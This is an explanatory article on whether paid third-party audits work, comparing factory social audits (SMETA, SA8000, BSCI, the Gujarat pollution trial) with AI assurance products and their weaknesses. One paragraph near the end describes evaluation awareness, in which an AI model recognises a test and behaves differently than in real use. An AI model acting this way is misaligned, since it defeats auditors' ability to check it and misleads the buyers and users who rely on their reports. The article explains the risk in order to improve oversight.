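# Does buying ethical assurance from third parties work for AI?

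## What buyers of ethical assurance get, in factories and in AI

Companies buy many things from suppliers they cannot watch. A clothing brand orders shirts from a factory on another continent, and the factory's owner promises legal wages and working fire exits. A bank licenses a program that ranks job applicants, and the vendor promises that it treats men and women alike. The buyer wants more than a promise, so it pays an outsider to check, or makes the supplier pay. The outsider provides third-party assurance, which is a statement about an organisation or product, intended for others to rely on, from a body that neither made it nor buys it.

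The clothing trade has bought this kind of assurance since the 1990s, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The record for AI is much shorter. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, found that few researchers had studied AI audits empirically, although Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC were selling them. The European Commission had also proposed compulsory outside assessment for some high-risk systems. Lawmakers in the United States have since begun to write outside checks into AI rules.

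### Who checks, and what the words mean

Most assurance schemes use terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the thing being inspected.

In a first-party check, the supplier examines itself, as when a factory manager fills in a questionnaire about working hours or an AI developer tests its own model and publishes the scores. A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a brand that sends its own inspectors to the factory or a bank whose security staff test a vendor's chatbot before signing. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product, such as a certification firm that inspects a factory against a published labour standard or a firm that inspects an AI vendor against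 a published management standard.

ISO classes a check by an outside firm as second-party if the firm acts for the purchaser and under the purchaser's control, as in a supply-chain audit, and as first-party if it works for the supplier and under the supplier's control. By these definitions, much of what the clothing trade calls third-party auditing is first- or second-party. The trade uses "third-party" for any inspection by an outside firm, as does most writing about factories.

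An auditor gathers evidence and judges it against requirements set beforehand. In a social audit, the auditor checks a workplace against a code on labour and safety, and might compare time cards with a 60-hour weekly limit. For AI, Mökander cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify faces by gender and found them significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

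A certificate is a third party's time-limited statement that an organisation, process or product meets a published standard. A sock factory can be certified to the labour standard SA8000, and a software vendor can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO says this assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

Attestation is the most ambiguous of these terms. ISO uses it for any formal statement that requirements have been shown to be met, which makes certification one kind of attestation. Accountants use it more narrowly, for a signed professional opinion on a claim by management, such as a brand's published count of the factories it inspected last year. This narrower sense is the useful one for buyers. The AI counterpart is the SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on a service company's security and related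 controls. Engineers also use "attestation" for cryptographic or hardware proof of which software a machine is running. The term "technical attestation" distinguishes this meaning from the others.

In accreditation, a body with authority approves the certifying firm itself after checking its competence and impartiality. For SA8000, that body is Social Accountability Accreditation Services, a department of the organisation that owns the standard. For ISO/IEC 42001, national accreditation bodies approve the firms that issue certificates to AI vendors.

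### A social audit from order to report

The most widely used social audit is SMETA, the Sedex Members Ethical Trade Audit. Sedex is a membership platform where buyers and suppliers share data, and its *Minimum Requirements* (2026) set out what an auditor must do at each stage.

The buying company, the supplier, the site itself or any other party with a legitimate interest can order an audit and pay for it. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), based largely on interviews with auditors and other industry insiders, cites an academic analysis of one large supplier to 70 brands. The analysis found that in nearly half the cases the brand required the factory to pay, and that an audit cost between $645 and $3,700. Factories often go through a consultant. The newsroom Type Investigations, which interviewed auditors, consultants and factory managers in India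 in 2019, found that manufacturers seldom approached an auditing firm directly. They hired a consultant to prepare them and put them in touch with an approved firm. Sedex allows consultants to attend a SMETA audit but bars them from interfering with the schedule or the choice of auditor.

Sedex permits announced audits, where the site knows the date, but recommends semi-announced or unannounced ones. In a semi-announced audit, the site knows only a window of at least three weeks, within which it may rule out about one day a week. In an unannounced audit, it gets no notice. Unless the audit is unannounced, the site normally receives an information pack two weeks ahead, with the agenda, the documents to have ready and the people who should be present. The visit must take place in a busy period, with at least 60 percent of the peak workforce on site.

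The minimum length of an audit depends on the number of workers. One auditor-day is eight hours on site, and a factory of 100 workers gets one. A factory of 800 gets three, and the auditors interview 42 workers, typically 12 alone and 30 in groups of five. They also read the wage and hour records of 42 workers for three separate months. Sedex expects the interviews to take about eight and a half of the 24 hours. At the top of the scale, a site with 20,000 workers gets a recommended eight auditor-days and 135 interviews, fewer than one for every hundred workers. No more than two auditors may work on a site.

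The visit opens with a meeting between the auditors, senior managers and any union or worker representatives. The auditor then walks through the factory during production, choosing the route from a site map and setting the pace, to look at exits, machines and chemicals and talk informally with workers. The auditor alone chooses whom to interview, as late as possible, so that managers have less chance to coach anyone. Individual interviews last at least 15 minutes and group interviews at least 30, with no manager in sight or earshot. Interviews away from the factory are optional. Workers' names stay out of the report, and everyone interviewed gets a telephone number to call in case of reprisals.

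The document review covers the most recent month, a peak month and a low or random one. The auditor looks for discrepancies by comparing payroll with time records, production and shipping records with both, and all of these records with what workers said. The US Department of Labor's *Key Topic* page on audit steps describes much the same sequence, but also lists interviews with labour brokers and a closing meeting with workers.

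At the closing meeting of a SMETA audit, the auditor goes through the findings with management and they agree on a corrective action plan with a deadline for each item, which managers sign. Some corrections need only photographs or documents sent by email. Others, including any that involve wages or hours, need a second visit. The auditing firm uploads the report to Sedex's platform, where the supplier can share it with many customers. Sedex treats the information as current for 24 months.

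A SMETA audit produces a list of findings. Sedex forbids auditing firms to issue a certificate, and its *Introduction to SMETA* (2025) rejects the idea of pass and fail and says the findings are meant to guide improvement. Someone who tells a buyer that a factory "passed SMETA" is therefore giving their own interpretation of the findings, and two buyers may interpret the same findings differently.

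### The factory codes and the trade around them

As brands moved production abroad, they came under public pressure over conditions at their suppliers, often in countries with weak labour law and little government inspection. According to Human Rights Watch, companies responded by writing voluntary codes of conduct and then needed someone to check them, which gave rise to private "social audits". Type Investigations reports that these were modelled on financial audits. But the modern financial audit began with a British act of 1844 that, as Mökander recounts, required directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Social audits were voluntary from the start, and the firms that carry them out compete for the work. At first each brand had its own code, so a factory with several customers faced several sets of demands, some of them conflicting. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights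 network, describes how criticism of these competing codes pushed the industry towards shared ones.

SA8000 was one of the earliest of these. The New York organisation Social Accountability International created it in 1997. Unlike SMETA, it leads to a certificate, on a three-year cycle with semi-announced surveillance audits in between. Social Accountability International's *SA8000® Standard* page reports more than 5,000 certified facilities with 2.8 million workers. A 2026 version of the standard is replacing the 2014 one.

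A buyer has to check the scope of an SA8000 certificate as well as its date. Social Accountability International's *SAI Procedure 200 Supplement* (2026) normally requires the scope to cover the complete premises, remote sites and home workers. A garment factory that sends its washing or dyeing elsewhere must either show effective control over that work or state openly that the certificate excludes it.

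The Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI) dates from 2003 and belongs to amfori, a business association. According to the Consumer Goods Forum's *SSCI Benchmarking Report amfori* (2025), suppliers undergo a full audit every two years, covering 13 performance areas. The auditor answers 81 questions with "yes", "no", "partial" or "not applicable". Since September 2024, amfori has refused requests for fully announced audits, according to Asia Garment Hub's summary *amfori BSCI*. BSCI does not issue certificates, as amfori (2025) stated publicly after a study described BSCI as a certification system.

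SMETA followed in 2004, from a platform that British retailers had founded three years earlier. It audits sites against local law and the Ethical Trading Initiative's Base Code, which is based on International Labour Organization conventions. Where the two differ, the site has to meet whichever protects workers more. The basic version covers labour standards, health and safety, and a short environmental check. A longer version adds business ethics and more on the environment, and takes an extra half auditor-day.

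Auditing firms carry out more than 60,000 SMETA audits (The Consumer Goods Forum, 2025) and more than 40,000 BSCI audits (The Consumer Goods Forum, 2026) a year. The money involved is harder to estimate. Human Rights Watch cites a figure of more than $300 million a year from the auditors' own professional association, which is now several years old. The order of magnitude looks about right, since 100,000 audits at the prices seen at one supplier's factories would cost roughly between $65 million and $370 million, excluding SA8000 and the brands' private programmes.

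### What is on sale for AI

AI buyers choose from a more varied set of products. Mökander divides AI audits into technology-oriented ones, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, and process-oriented ones, which examine the governance and quality management of the company behind it. The difference matters to buyers because an auditor can complete a process-oriented audit without querying the model. The products below include both kinds.

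| Product | Who pays | What the auditor examines | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor | The organisation: its controls over security and, if it chooses, related matters such as privacy | Type I covers one date, Type II a past period of some months; buyers usually expect a new report each year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor or developer | The process: how the organisation manages its AI work | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
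| AIUC-1 certificate | The vendor | Process and behaviour: the vendor's controls, plus tests of the AI agent | One year, with repeat tests each quarter |
| Bias audit | The employer that uses the software, or its vendor | Behaviour: how often the system selects people from different groups, or how it scores them | One year under New York City's hiring law |
| Outside testing of a frontier model | The developer, a government or the tester's own funders | Behaviour: dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, conduct in test tasks | No fixed term; the result belongs to the version under test |

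The newcomer, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and frontier developers are the companies that train them.

As with factories, the audited party often pays for the audit, though governments and donors fund some of the testing of frontier models. A bigger difference is that a vendor can replace the model behind its product overnight and keep the product's name, while a factory building changes little between visits. Auditors using SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 deal with this by examining the organisation, which changes slowly. A test of behaviour comes closer to what the bank in the opening example wants to know, but its result applies only to the software version and inputs tested.

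### Three questions for the evidence

An audit can miss the problem it was meant to find. A factory that keeps two sets of time cards will show the auditor the set without violations, and a hiring program may go wrong only for a kind of applicant the tester never thought of. A favourable result for a party that has the problem is a false pass, and nobody reading the report can tell it from a true one.

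An auditor who notices unpaid overtime must still decide whether to report it in a document that the factory has paid for and the factory's customers will read. The brands, software buyers, regulators and workers who rely on an audit have only this document to go on, and often they can't see even that. Auditing firms do not normally publish social audit reports, so the workers whom an audit concerns rarely see what the auditor wrote.

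An auditing firm can report findings and suggest corrections to whoever paid for the audit, as Human Rights Watch points out, but it cannot force an improvement. The factory has to provide the back pay, sometimes with the brand's money or under threat of losing orders. With AI, the vendor has to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model, and the customer needs some way of knowing that it did.

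## Why a paid inspection can give a false pass

Even without a bribe, an auditor can favour a client without noticing it, a supplier can hide a problem from an honest auditor, and a careful check can be too small to find a rare fault. Economists, psychologists and accounting scholars have modelled these cases separately, mostly for financial audits, credit ratings and factories, and some of their reasoning applies to AI better than the rest.

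### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor finds a locked fire exit at a factory that pays for its own audits. If the auditor reports it, the factory may hire someone else next year. If the auditor keeps quiet, a fire or a journalist may later expose the false pass. Let R be the future fees from this client, p the chance of exposure, and L the auditor's loss if exposure comes. An auditor who cares only about money reports the exit when

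p × L > R

If the client is worth $50,000 in future fees and exposure would cost the auditor $1 million, the auditor is better off financially reporting a hazard only when p, the chance that a false pass is exposed, is above 5 percent. Even 5 percent can be hard to reach, because a false pass usually comes to light only if the hazard causes harm and someone then asks who inspected the building. If one hidden hazard in twenty causes an accident and half the inquiries reach the auditor, p is 2.5 percent. The expected loss is then $25,000, half of what the client is worth.

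The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained where R and L come from in two 1981 papers, which Simunic and Stein summarise in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986). An auditor spends the most on a client in the first year, because it has to learn the business. Competing firms therefore bid less than the first year will cost them and recover the loss from later fees. If the client leaves early, the auditor doesn't recover the loss, which gives the client leverage. But an auditor publicly caught covering up for one client may lose its other clients too. DeAngelo called the income from those other clients a "collateral bond" against cheating, and expected large firms to be more independent because they had more of this income to lose.

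DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. Simunic and Stein found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague, and pointed out that nobody had demonstrated the learning curve the argument rests on.

The evidence on whether inspectors favor the clients who pay them is mixed. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, examined whether auditors go easy on their highest-paying clients. It found the reverse among companies in possible distress, where auditors were more likely to formally warn larger clients that they might not survive. The evidence from vehicle testing is less reassuring. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in many industries, cites research in which car owners tended not to return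 to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars. Stations that sold more additional services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a false pass is more likely to be discovered in a financial audit than in an exhaust test. When a large listed company collapses, shareholders sue and somebody reads the audit file, but nobody traces a dirty exhaust back to the testing station. Social audits are probably more like exhaust tests when they check for unpaid overtime, which can go on for years without any event that brings in outsiders. They are probably more like financial audits when they check fire safety, because a fire can bring outsiders in.

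The inequality also depends on auditors making the calculation, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most never do. In their account, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice through one year. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. At each step, speaking up brings a certain and immediate loss, while the penalty for silence is distant and may never come. People who must choose between a sure loss and a gamble on a bigger one tend to gamble, so an auditor may stay quiet even when p × L is somewhat larger than R. The stakes also differ between the auditing firm and its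 staff, because losing a client that the firm could easily do without may end the career of the partner who runs that account.

Experiments support the idea that such bias is sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements matched their private judgments, which suggests that they believed what they said. *Contingent economic rents* found bias among professionals too. It gave 73 partners from four of the five largest accounting firms a case in which future income from the client either was or was not at stake. The prospect of that income strengthened their wish to keep the client and biased how they interpreted the information before they had reached a decision. These are laboratory results,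 and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether consulting fees have biased real financial audits.

If auditors sincerely believe their biased reports are honest, heavier penalties should do little, because they don't expect to be punished. Changing whom auditors depend on should do more. There is field evidence that incentives matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that included assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool.

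All of this applies to AI, because the auditor still has a client to keep. The value of p may be lower than in a factory, since a rejected job applicant can't see the pattern across thousands of applicants that would reveal a biased program. Secrecy lowers p further. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the results. Outsiders can sometimes expose problems in an AI product by querying it themselves, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face classification, but companies have resisted. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. L may also be small, because by DeAngelo's reasoning a new auditing firm with a handful of AI clients has little business to lose.

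### Shopping for a result

Even if every auditor reports honestly, a client can get a false pass by choosing which reports the buyer sees. The best-studied case is credit ratings. A company that wants to sell bonds approaches a rating agency, sees the proposed rating, and typically pays only if it decides to publish. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modeled this trade in *The Credit Ratings Game* after many top-rated mortgage products collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

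In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer pays only for a good rating, so the agency earns nothing by honestly reporting a bad signal. Some investors understand this, while others take ratings at face value. If an investment defaults after the agency rated it good despite a bad signal, investors learn this and ignore the agency from then on.

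The agency therefore inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation. This is the auditor's inequality again, with p, the chance of exposure, split into two parts. The agency is exposed only if its bad signal was right and the bad investment defaults. If the signal is right nine times in ten and one bad investment in five defaults, p is 18 percent. In a boom, fewer investments default, which lowers p, and more buyers are trusting, which raises the fee. Cautious investors learn nothing from an inflated rating and trusting ones buy too much, which leaves the market worse off than if there were no agency.

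Bolton and colleagues find that, across a broad range of assumptions, two rating agencies serve the market worse than one. A second agency adds information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. They quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

Investors who know about ratings shopping can correct for the average bias it causes, but not for the bias in a particular rating. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) shows that the problem arises when outsiders don't know which ratings an issuer obtained. If investors know that a rating exists, they take nondisclosure as a bad sign, which forces the issuer to disclose it. If they are unsure, the issuer can hide a poor rating, and this makes every published rating a noisier signal, including those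 of honest issuers.

Paying the agency before it proposes a rating would remove its reason to inflate the rating, according to Bolton and colleagues, but an issuer could still try several agencies and publish the best result. Only compulsory disclosure of every rating prevents this. Upfront payment also gives the agency less reason to invest in accuracy, because it collects its fee whatever it reports, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

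Shopping for a favorable assessment is likely to be easier for AI vendors than for factories. A factory that wants a second opinion has to host another visit, while an AI vendor can run a dozen published tests in an afternoon and put the best score in its brochure. The vendor can also choose the test as well as the tester. A buyer who receives a good report should therefore ask what other assessments the vendor commissioned and which versions of the product they covered.

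### When stricter audits bring more hiding

A supplier can spend money on removing a hazard or on hiding it from the auditor. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, modelled a supplier that does some of both and loses the order if it fails the audit. They found that, under some conditions, more auditing leads the supplier to put more effort into hiding hazards and less into removing them.

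Suppose a factory has a hazard. Spending on care removes it with probability r. If the hazard is still there, spending on concealment hides it with probability h, and the auditor finds an unhidden hazard with probability a. The factory then fails the audit with probability

a × (1 − r) × (1 − h)

Taking care helps the factory pass only if the auditor would otherwise have found the hazard, so the value of care to the owner depends on a × (1 − h). A stricter audit raises a, but it also makes concealment more worthwhile, which raises h. If h rises fast enough, the product falls and the owner spends less on care.

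In this invented example, the order is worth $100,000 to the factory, care costs $60,000 × r², and hiding costs $40,000 × h². The owner's most profitable choices are then as follows.

| Chance that the auditor finds an unhidden hazard | Chance that the factory removes the hazard | Chance that hiding would succeed | Chance of passing the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 22% | 86% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 81% |
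| 50% | 21% | 49% | 80% |
| 70% | 15% | 74% | 85% |

Making a weak audit stricter works at first. Beyond about 50 percent strictness, further tightening makes the factory more dangerous but raises the pass rate, so a buyer who looked only at the pass rate would think the stricter audits were working.

The turning point in this example comes where hiding succeeds half the time. In general, it depends on how steeply the cost of hiding rises. If each further bit of hiding costs much more than the last, suppliers respond to stricter audits with more care. According to the published version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, stricter audits reduce care if the supplier is likely to hide successfully.

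When that condition holds, other policies that seem sensible can also backfire, including publicising bad audit reports, lending suppliers money, penalising them for harm or for deceiving auditors, and even making deception harder. Paying suppliers more, which labour campaigners often recommend, also leads them to take less care, because they have more reason to hide problems when an order is more profitable. A buyer may do better by committing in advance to a low level of auditing.

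These results come from a model with one supplier and one buyer, who drops the supplier after a failed audit. A brand that responds to problems with a repair plan and continued orders gives its factories less reason to hide them. Plambeck and Taylor have only anecdotal evidence that the condition is common, although the deception investigators have recorded at factories suggests that hiding problems there is often easy.

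An AI vendor faces the same choice between repairing a product and making it look sound, so the same mechanism applies wherever looking sound is easy. It is easy when the auditor relies on documents the vendor wrote or test questions the vendor has seen. The vendor has a harder time when the auditor can test the version customers use, with new questions, on days the vendor cannot predict. Doubling the length of a questionnaire and doubling an auditor's access both make an audit stricter, but the longer questionnaire is much more likely to backfire.

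Plambeck and Taylor's results also apply to suppliers who pass work on to unauthorised subcontractors. Many AI products have a similar gap, since a vendor can build on another company's model that the audit didn't cover.

### What a buyer can infer from a pass

How much a pass should reassure a buyer depends on how common the problem is, how often the audit catches it, and how often the audit fails a sound supplier by mistake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 suppliers have a serious problem. If the audit catches half of them, the other 100 pass. If it wrongly fails 5 percent of the 800 sound suppliers, 760 of those pass. Of the 860 suppliers that pass, 100 have the problem, which is about 12 percent, compared with 20 percent of all suppliers before the audit.

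If the audit catches only a fifth of the bad suppliers, 160 of them pass, and a supplier that passes still has about a 17 percent chance of being bad. The buyer has paid for 1,000 audits and lowered the risk only from 20 percent to about 17 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, the audit would have to catch 80 percent of the bad suppliers.

More audits may or may not help, depending on who controls the results.

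| Audit arrangement | Bad suppliers that pass, of 200 | Sound suppliers that pass, of 800 | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit that catches half | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| One audit that catches a fifth | 160 | 760 | 17% |
| Two audits that each catch half; the supplier must pass both | 50 | 722 | 6% |
| Up to three audits that each catch half; the supplier shows only the best | 175 | 800 | 18% |

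The rows with several audits are correct only if one auditor's misses are unrelated to another's. A factory with convincing fake time cards will fool both auditors in the same way, so the second audit adds almost nothing.

A failed audit is more informative than a pass. If the audit catches half of the suppliers with the problem, 140 suppliers fail and 100 of them have it, so a fail raises the probability that a supplier has the problem from 20 percent to 71 percent. Buyers therefore have good reason to focus more on fails than on passes.

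The same arithmetic applies to AI, but buyers rarely know the numbers it requires. An auditor's catch rate also varies from one problem to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested face recognition products regularly for years before 2019. According to Raji and colleagues, it had failed to measure differences between demographic groups, and so overlooked that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Its catch rate for that problem was zero, however well its tests measured overall accuracy.

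Vendors can exploit the difference between what an auditor checked and what a buyer assumes they checked. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised that its accuracy was perfect across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The method did not assess how the company had collected its photographs of faces, which was the subject of lawsuits.

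Someone could estimate how often a software auditor misses flaws by planting known flaws in copies of a program, giving the auditor the copies and counting how many of the flaws the auditor reports. Testing a fire-exit inspector this way would be unethical because the planted flaws could endanger people.

### Clean tests and rare failures

An auditor who tests a system's behaviour often has only passed tests to report. Suppose the system fails in a fraction f of uses, and the auditor draws n test cases at random from real use. The chance that all n pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) for small f. That chance drops to 5 percent when n × f is about 3, so after n passed tests with no failures, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

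For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers use the system a million times a day, a perfect test record is compatible with 300 failures a day. The auditor would need about three million clean tests to support a claim of fewer than one failure a day.

Factory audits have the same limit, with much smaller samples. In the SMETA audit of an 800-worker factory, the auditors read the pay records of 42 workers. Even with accurate records and workers chosen at random, if about 50 workers were underpaid, the sample would have a 5 percent chance of including none of them. But underpayment in a factory usually affects whole departments and the auditor has other ways to notice it, while a fault in an AI system may appear only in response to an unusual combination of words.

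The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble use, which is its weak point for AI. Suppose a hiring program treats applicants with foreign degrees badly, and these applicants make up 1 percent of the test cases. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 100 concern them, so the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 3 percent rather than 0.03 percent. If the test set includes none of them, there is no bound for that group. Misuse is even harder to test for, because people who want to misuse a system do not pick their inputs at random. They keep looking until something works and then tell others, so a failure that is one in a million among ordinary requests may be routine among theirs.

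### How far the factory analogy goes

Raji and colleagues argue that auditing the automated decisions of a large technology platform can be as complex as searching a large supply chain for human rights violations. They see the same weaknesses in AI audits as in corporate audits of social and environmental conduct: companies that choose and pay their own auditors, trouble with access, vague standards, and findings kept secret by nondisclosure agreements. They warn that certificates risk becoming "cheap talk" when nobody can say exactly what the auditor examined.

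They also compared 13 existing audit schemes, from organic labels to nursing homes. Every scheme in which the audited party chose and paid a third-party auditor required the auditor to be accredited. All 13 gave auditors some access to confidential material, whether premises, records or laboratory samples. Third parties who want to examine AI have often had to work without such access. Their conclusion is close to ISO's definitions. An audit that the audited party buys and controls, with little obligation to act afterwards, "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", they write.

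That comparison is persuasive about institutions but weaker about the thing being inspected, because software differs from a factory in ways that could make AI audits much better. An auditor can take an exact copy of a program and examine it for weeks without interrupting anyone's work. A second auditor can repeat the measurements on the same copy, whereas rechecking a factory means another visit, by which time conditions may have changed. Each further test takes little effort, so the sample can run to many thousands. A computer can also log what the system did in ordinary use, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a manager's memory or handwritten time cards. These advantages depend on the vendor giving the auditor access, and a vendor that controls the logs can leave things out of them.

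Other differences make AI harder to audit. If a vendor updates its model every month, a yearly test covers one version in twelve, and a small change may bring back a fault that an earlier version had fixed. A general-purpose assistant also receives requests that nobody had thought of when the auditor wrote the test, whereas a labour code can list what an inspector should check, such as whether an exit is locked. For this reason, Raji and colleagues recommend narrower questions that an auditor can answer, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. The buyer must then remember that the answer covers only housing advertisements.

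An AI model may behave differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This has no close parallel in factories, where staging good conditions for an auditor requires a manager who knows the auditor is coming. The test itself might give a model the cue, without anyone at the vendor intending it, so a false pass is possible even when the vendor and auditor are honest. More tests of the same kind would not help, since none of them would resemble real use. The auditor would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of what it does for ordinary customers, which the vendor or its customers would have to provide.

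## Controlled experiments on auditors and on enforcement

Someone has to repeat auditors' measurements to find out how often they give a false pass. Duflo and colleagues did this at industrial plants in Gujarat in 2009 and 2010, and they also changed how half of the plants got their auditors. The trial measured how unreliable client-paid audits were and tested whether a different arrangement would improve them.

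### Audits for less than the cost of measuring

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its water and air, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

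Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but on paper the scheme had serious safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Taking the required samples at a textile plant and analysing them in a laboratory cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

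### The four changes

The trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for an audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the other 240 as a control group.

At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and each plant had to accept its auditor. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of an average audit and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning. In these back-checks, they measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, typically 10 days after the auditor. The colleges were experienced in such work, but the scheme's rules barred them from auditing plants of this class.

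The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading, divided the difference by the normal spread of that pollutant, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Overstatements and understatements cancel out in this kind of average, so an auditor could score well despite being wrong about particular plants.

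Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know that anyone might repeat their work.

### What the back-checks found

The pattern was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, and put 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit, but also more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring, even when the true reading would have made the client look better.

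Across all pollutants, 56 percent of back-check readings at control plants were within the limits. Another 29 percent were over the limits, but auditors reported compliance. This 29 percent is the trial's measure of false compliance, and it is a share of readings rather than plants. A plant typically had about seven readings.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
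| Particulate readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false compliance reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors still made up numbers, since they reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than appeared in the back-checks.

Temporary clean-ups by plants can't explain much of the gap in the control group. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a manager could have run the filters on the day of the audit and switched them off before the back-check. Plants in the reformed group had more reason to do this, yet the gap there nearly closed.

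The reform changed how individual firms reported and did not merely attract more honest ones. Nine audit firms worked under both arrangements in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired it.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, mainly because of cleaner water. At plants whose waste water was not treated further elsewhere, a difference of that size in organic pollution would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

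The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the greatest risk of punishment. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit could ignore a truthful audit at little risk.

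### Why the package worked, and where it might not

The reform changed every term in the calculation described earlier, in which an auditor gains by reporting a problem when p × L exceeds R. Random assignment and central payment cut R, the future fees at stake, to almost nothing, because the plant could neither rehire nor dismiss the auditor. Back-checks raised p, the chance of exposure. If each of a team's 15 plants had an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, the team would have only about a 4 percent chance of going a year without one. The bonus and the fear of losing certification both raised L, the loss from exposure.

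Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to cover the laboratory bill would still have to invent readings.

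Two comparisons give some hints about the effects of the reform's separate parts. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. In the control group, audit firms that had recently had a surprise back-check reported more accurately. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

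A companion report, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from another experiment run at the same time. Retired board staff roughly doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. The plants received more citations for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The extra inspections seem to have achieved less than changing whom the auditor worked for.

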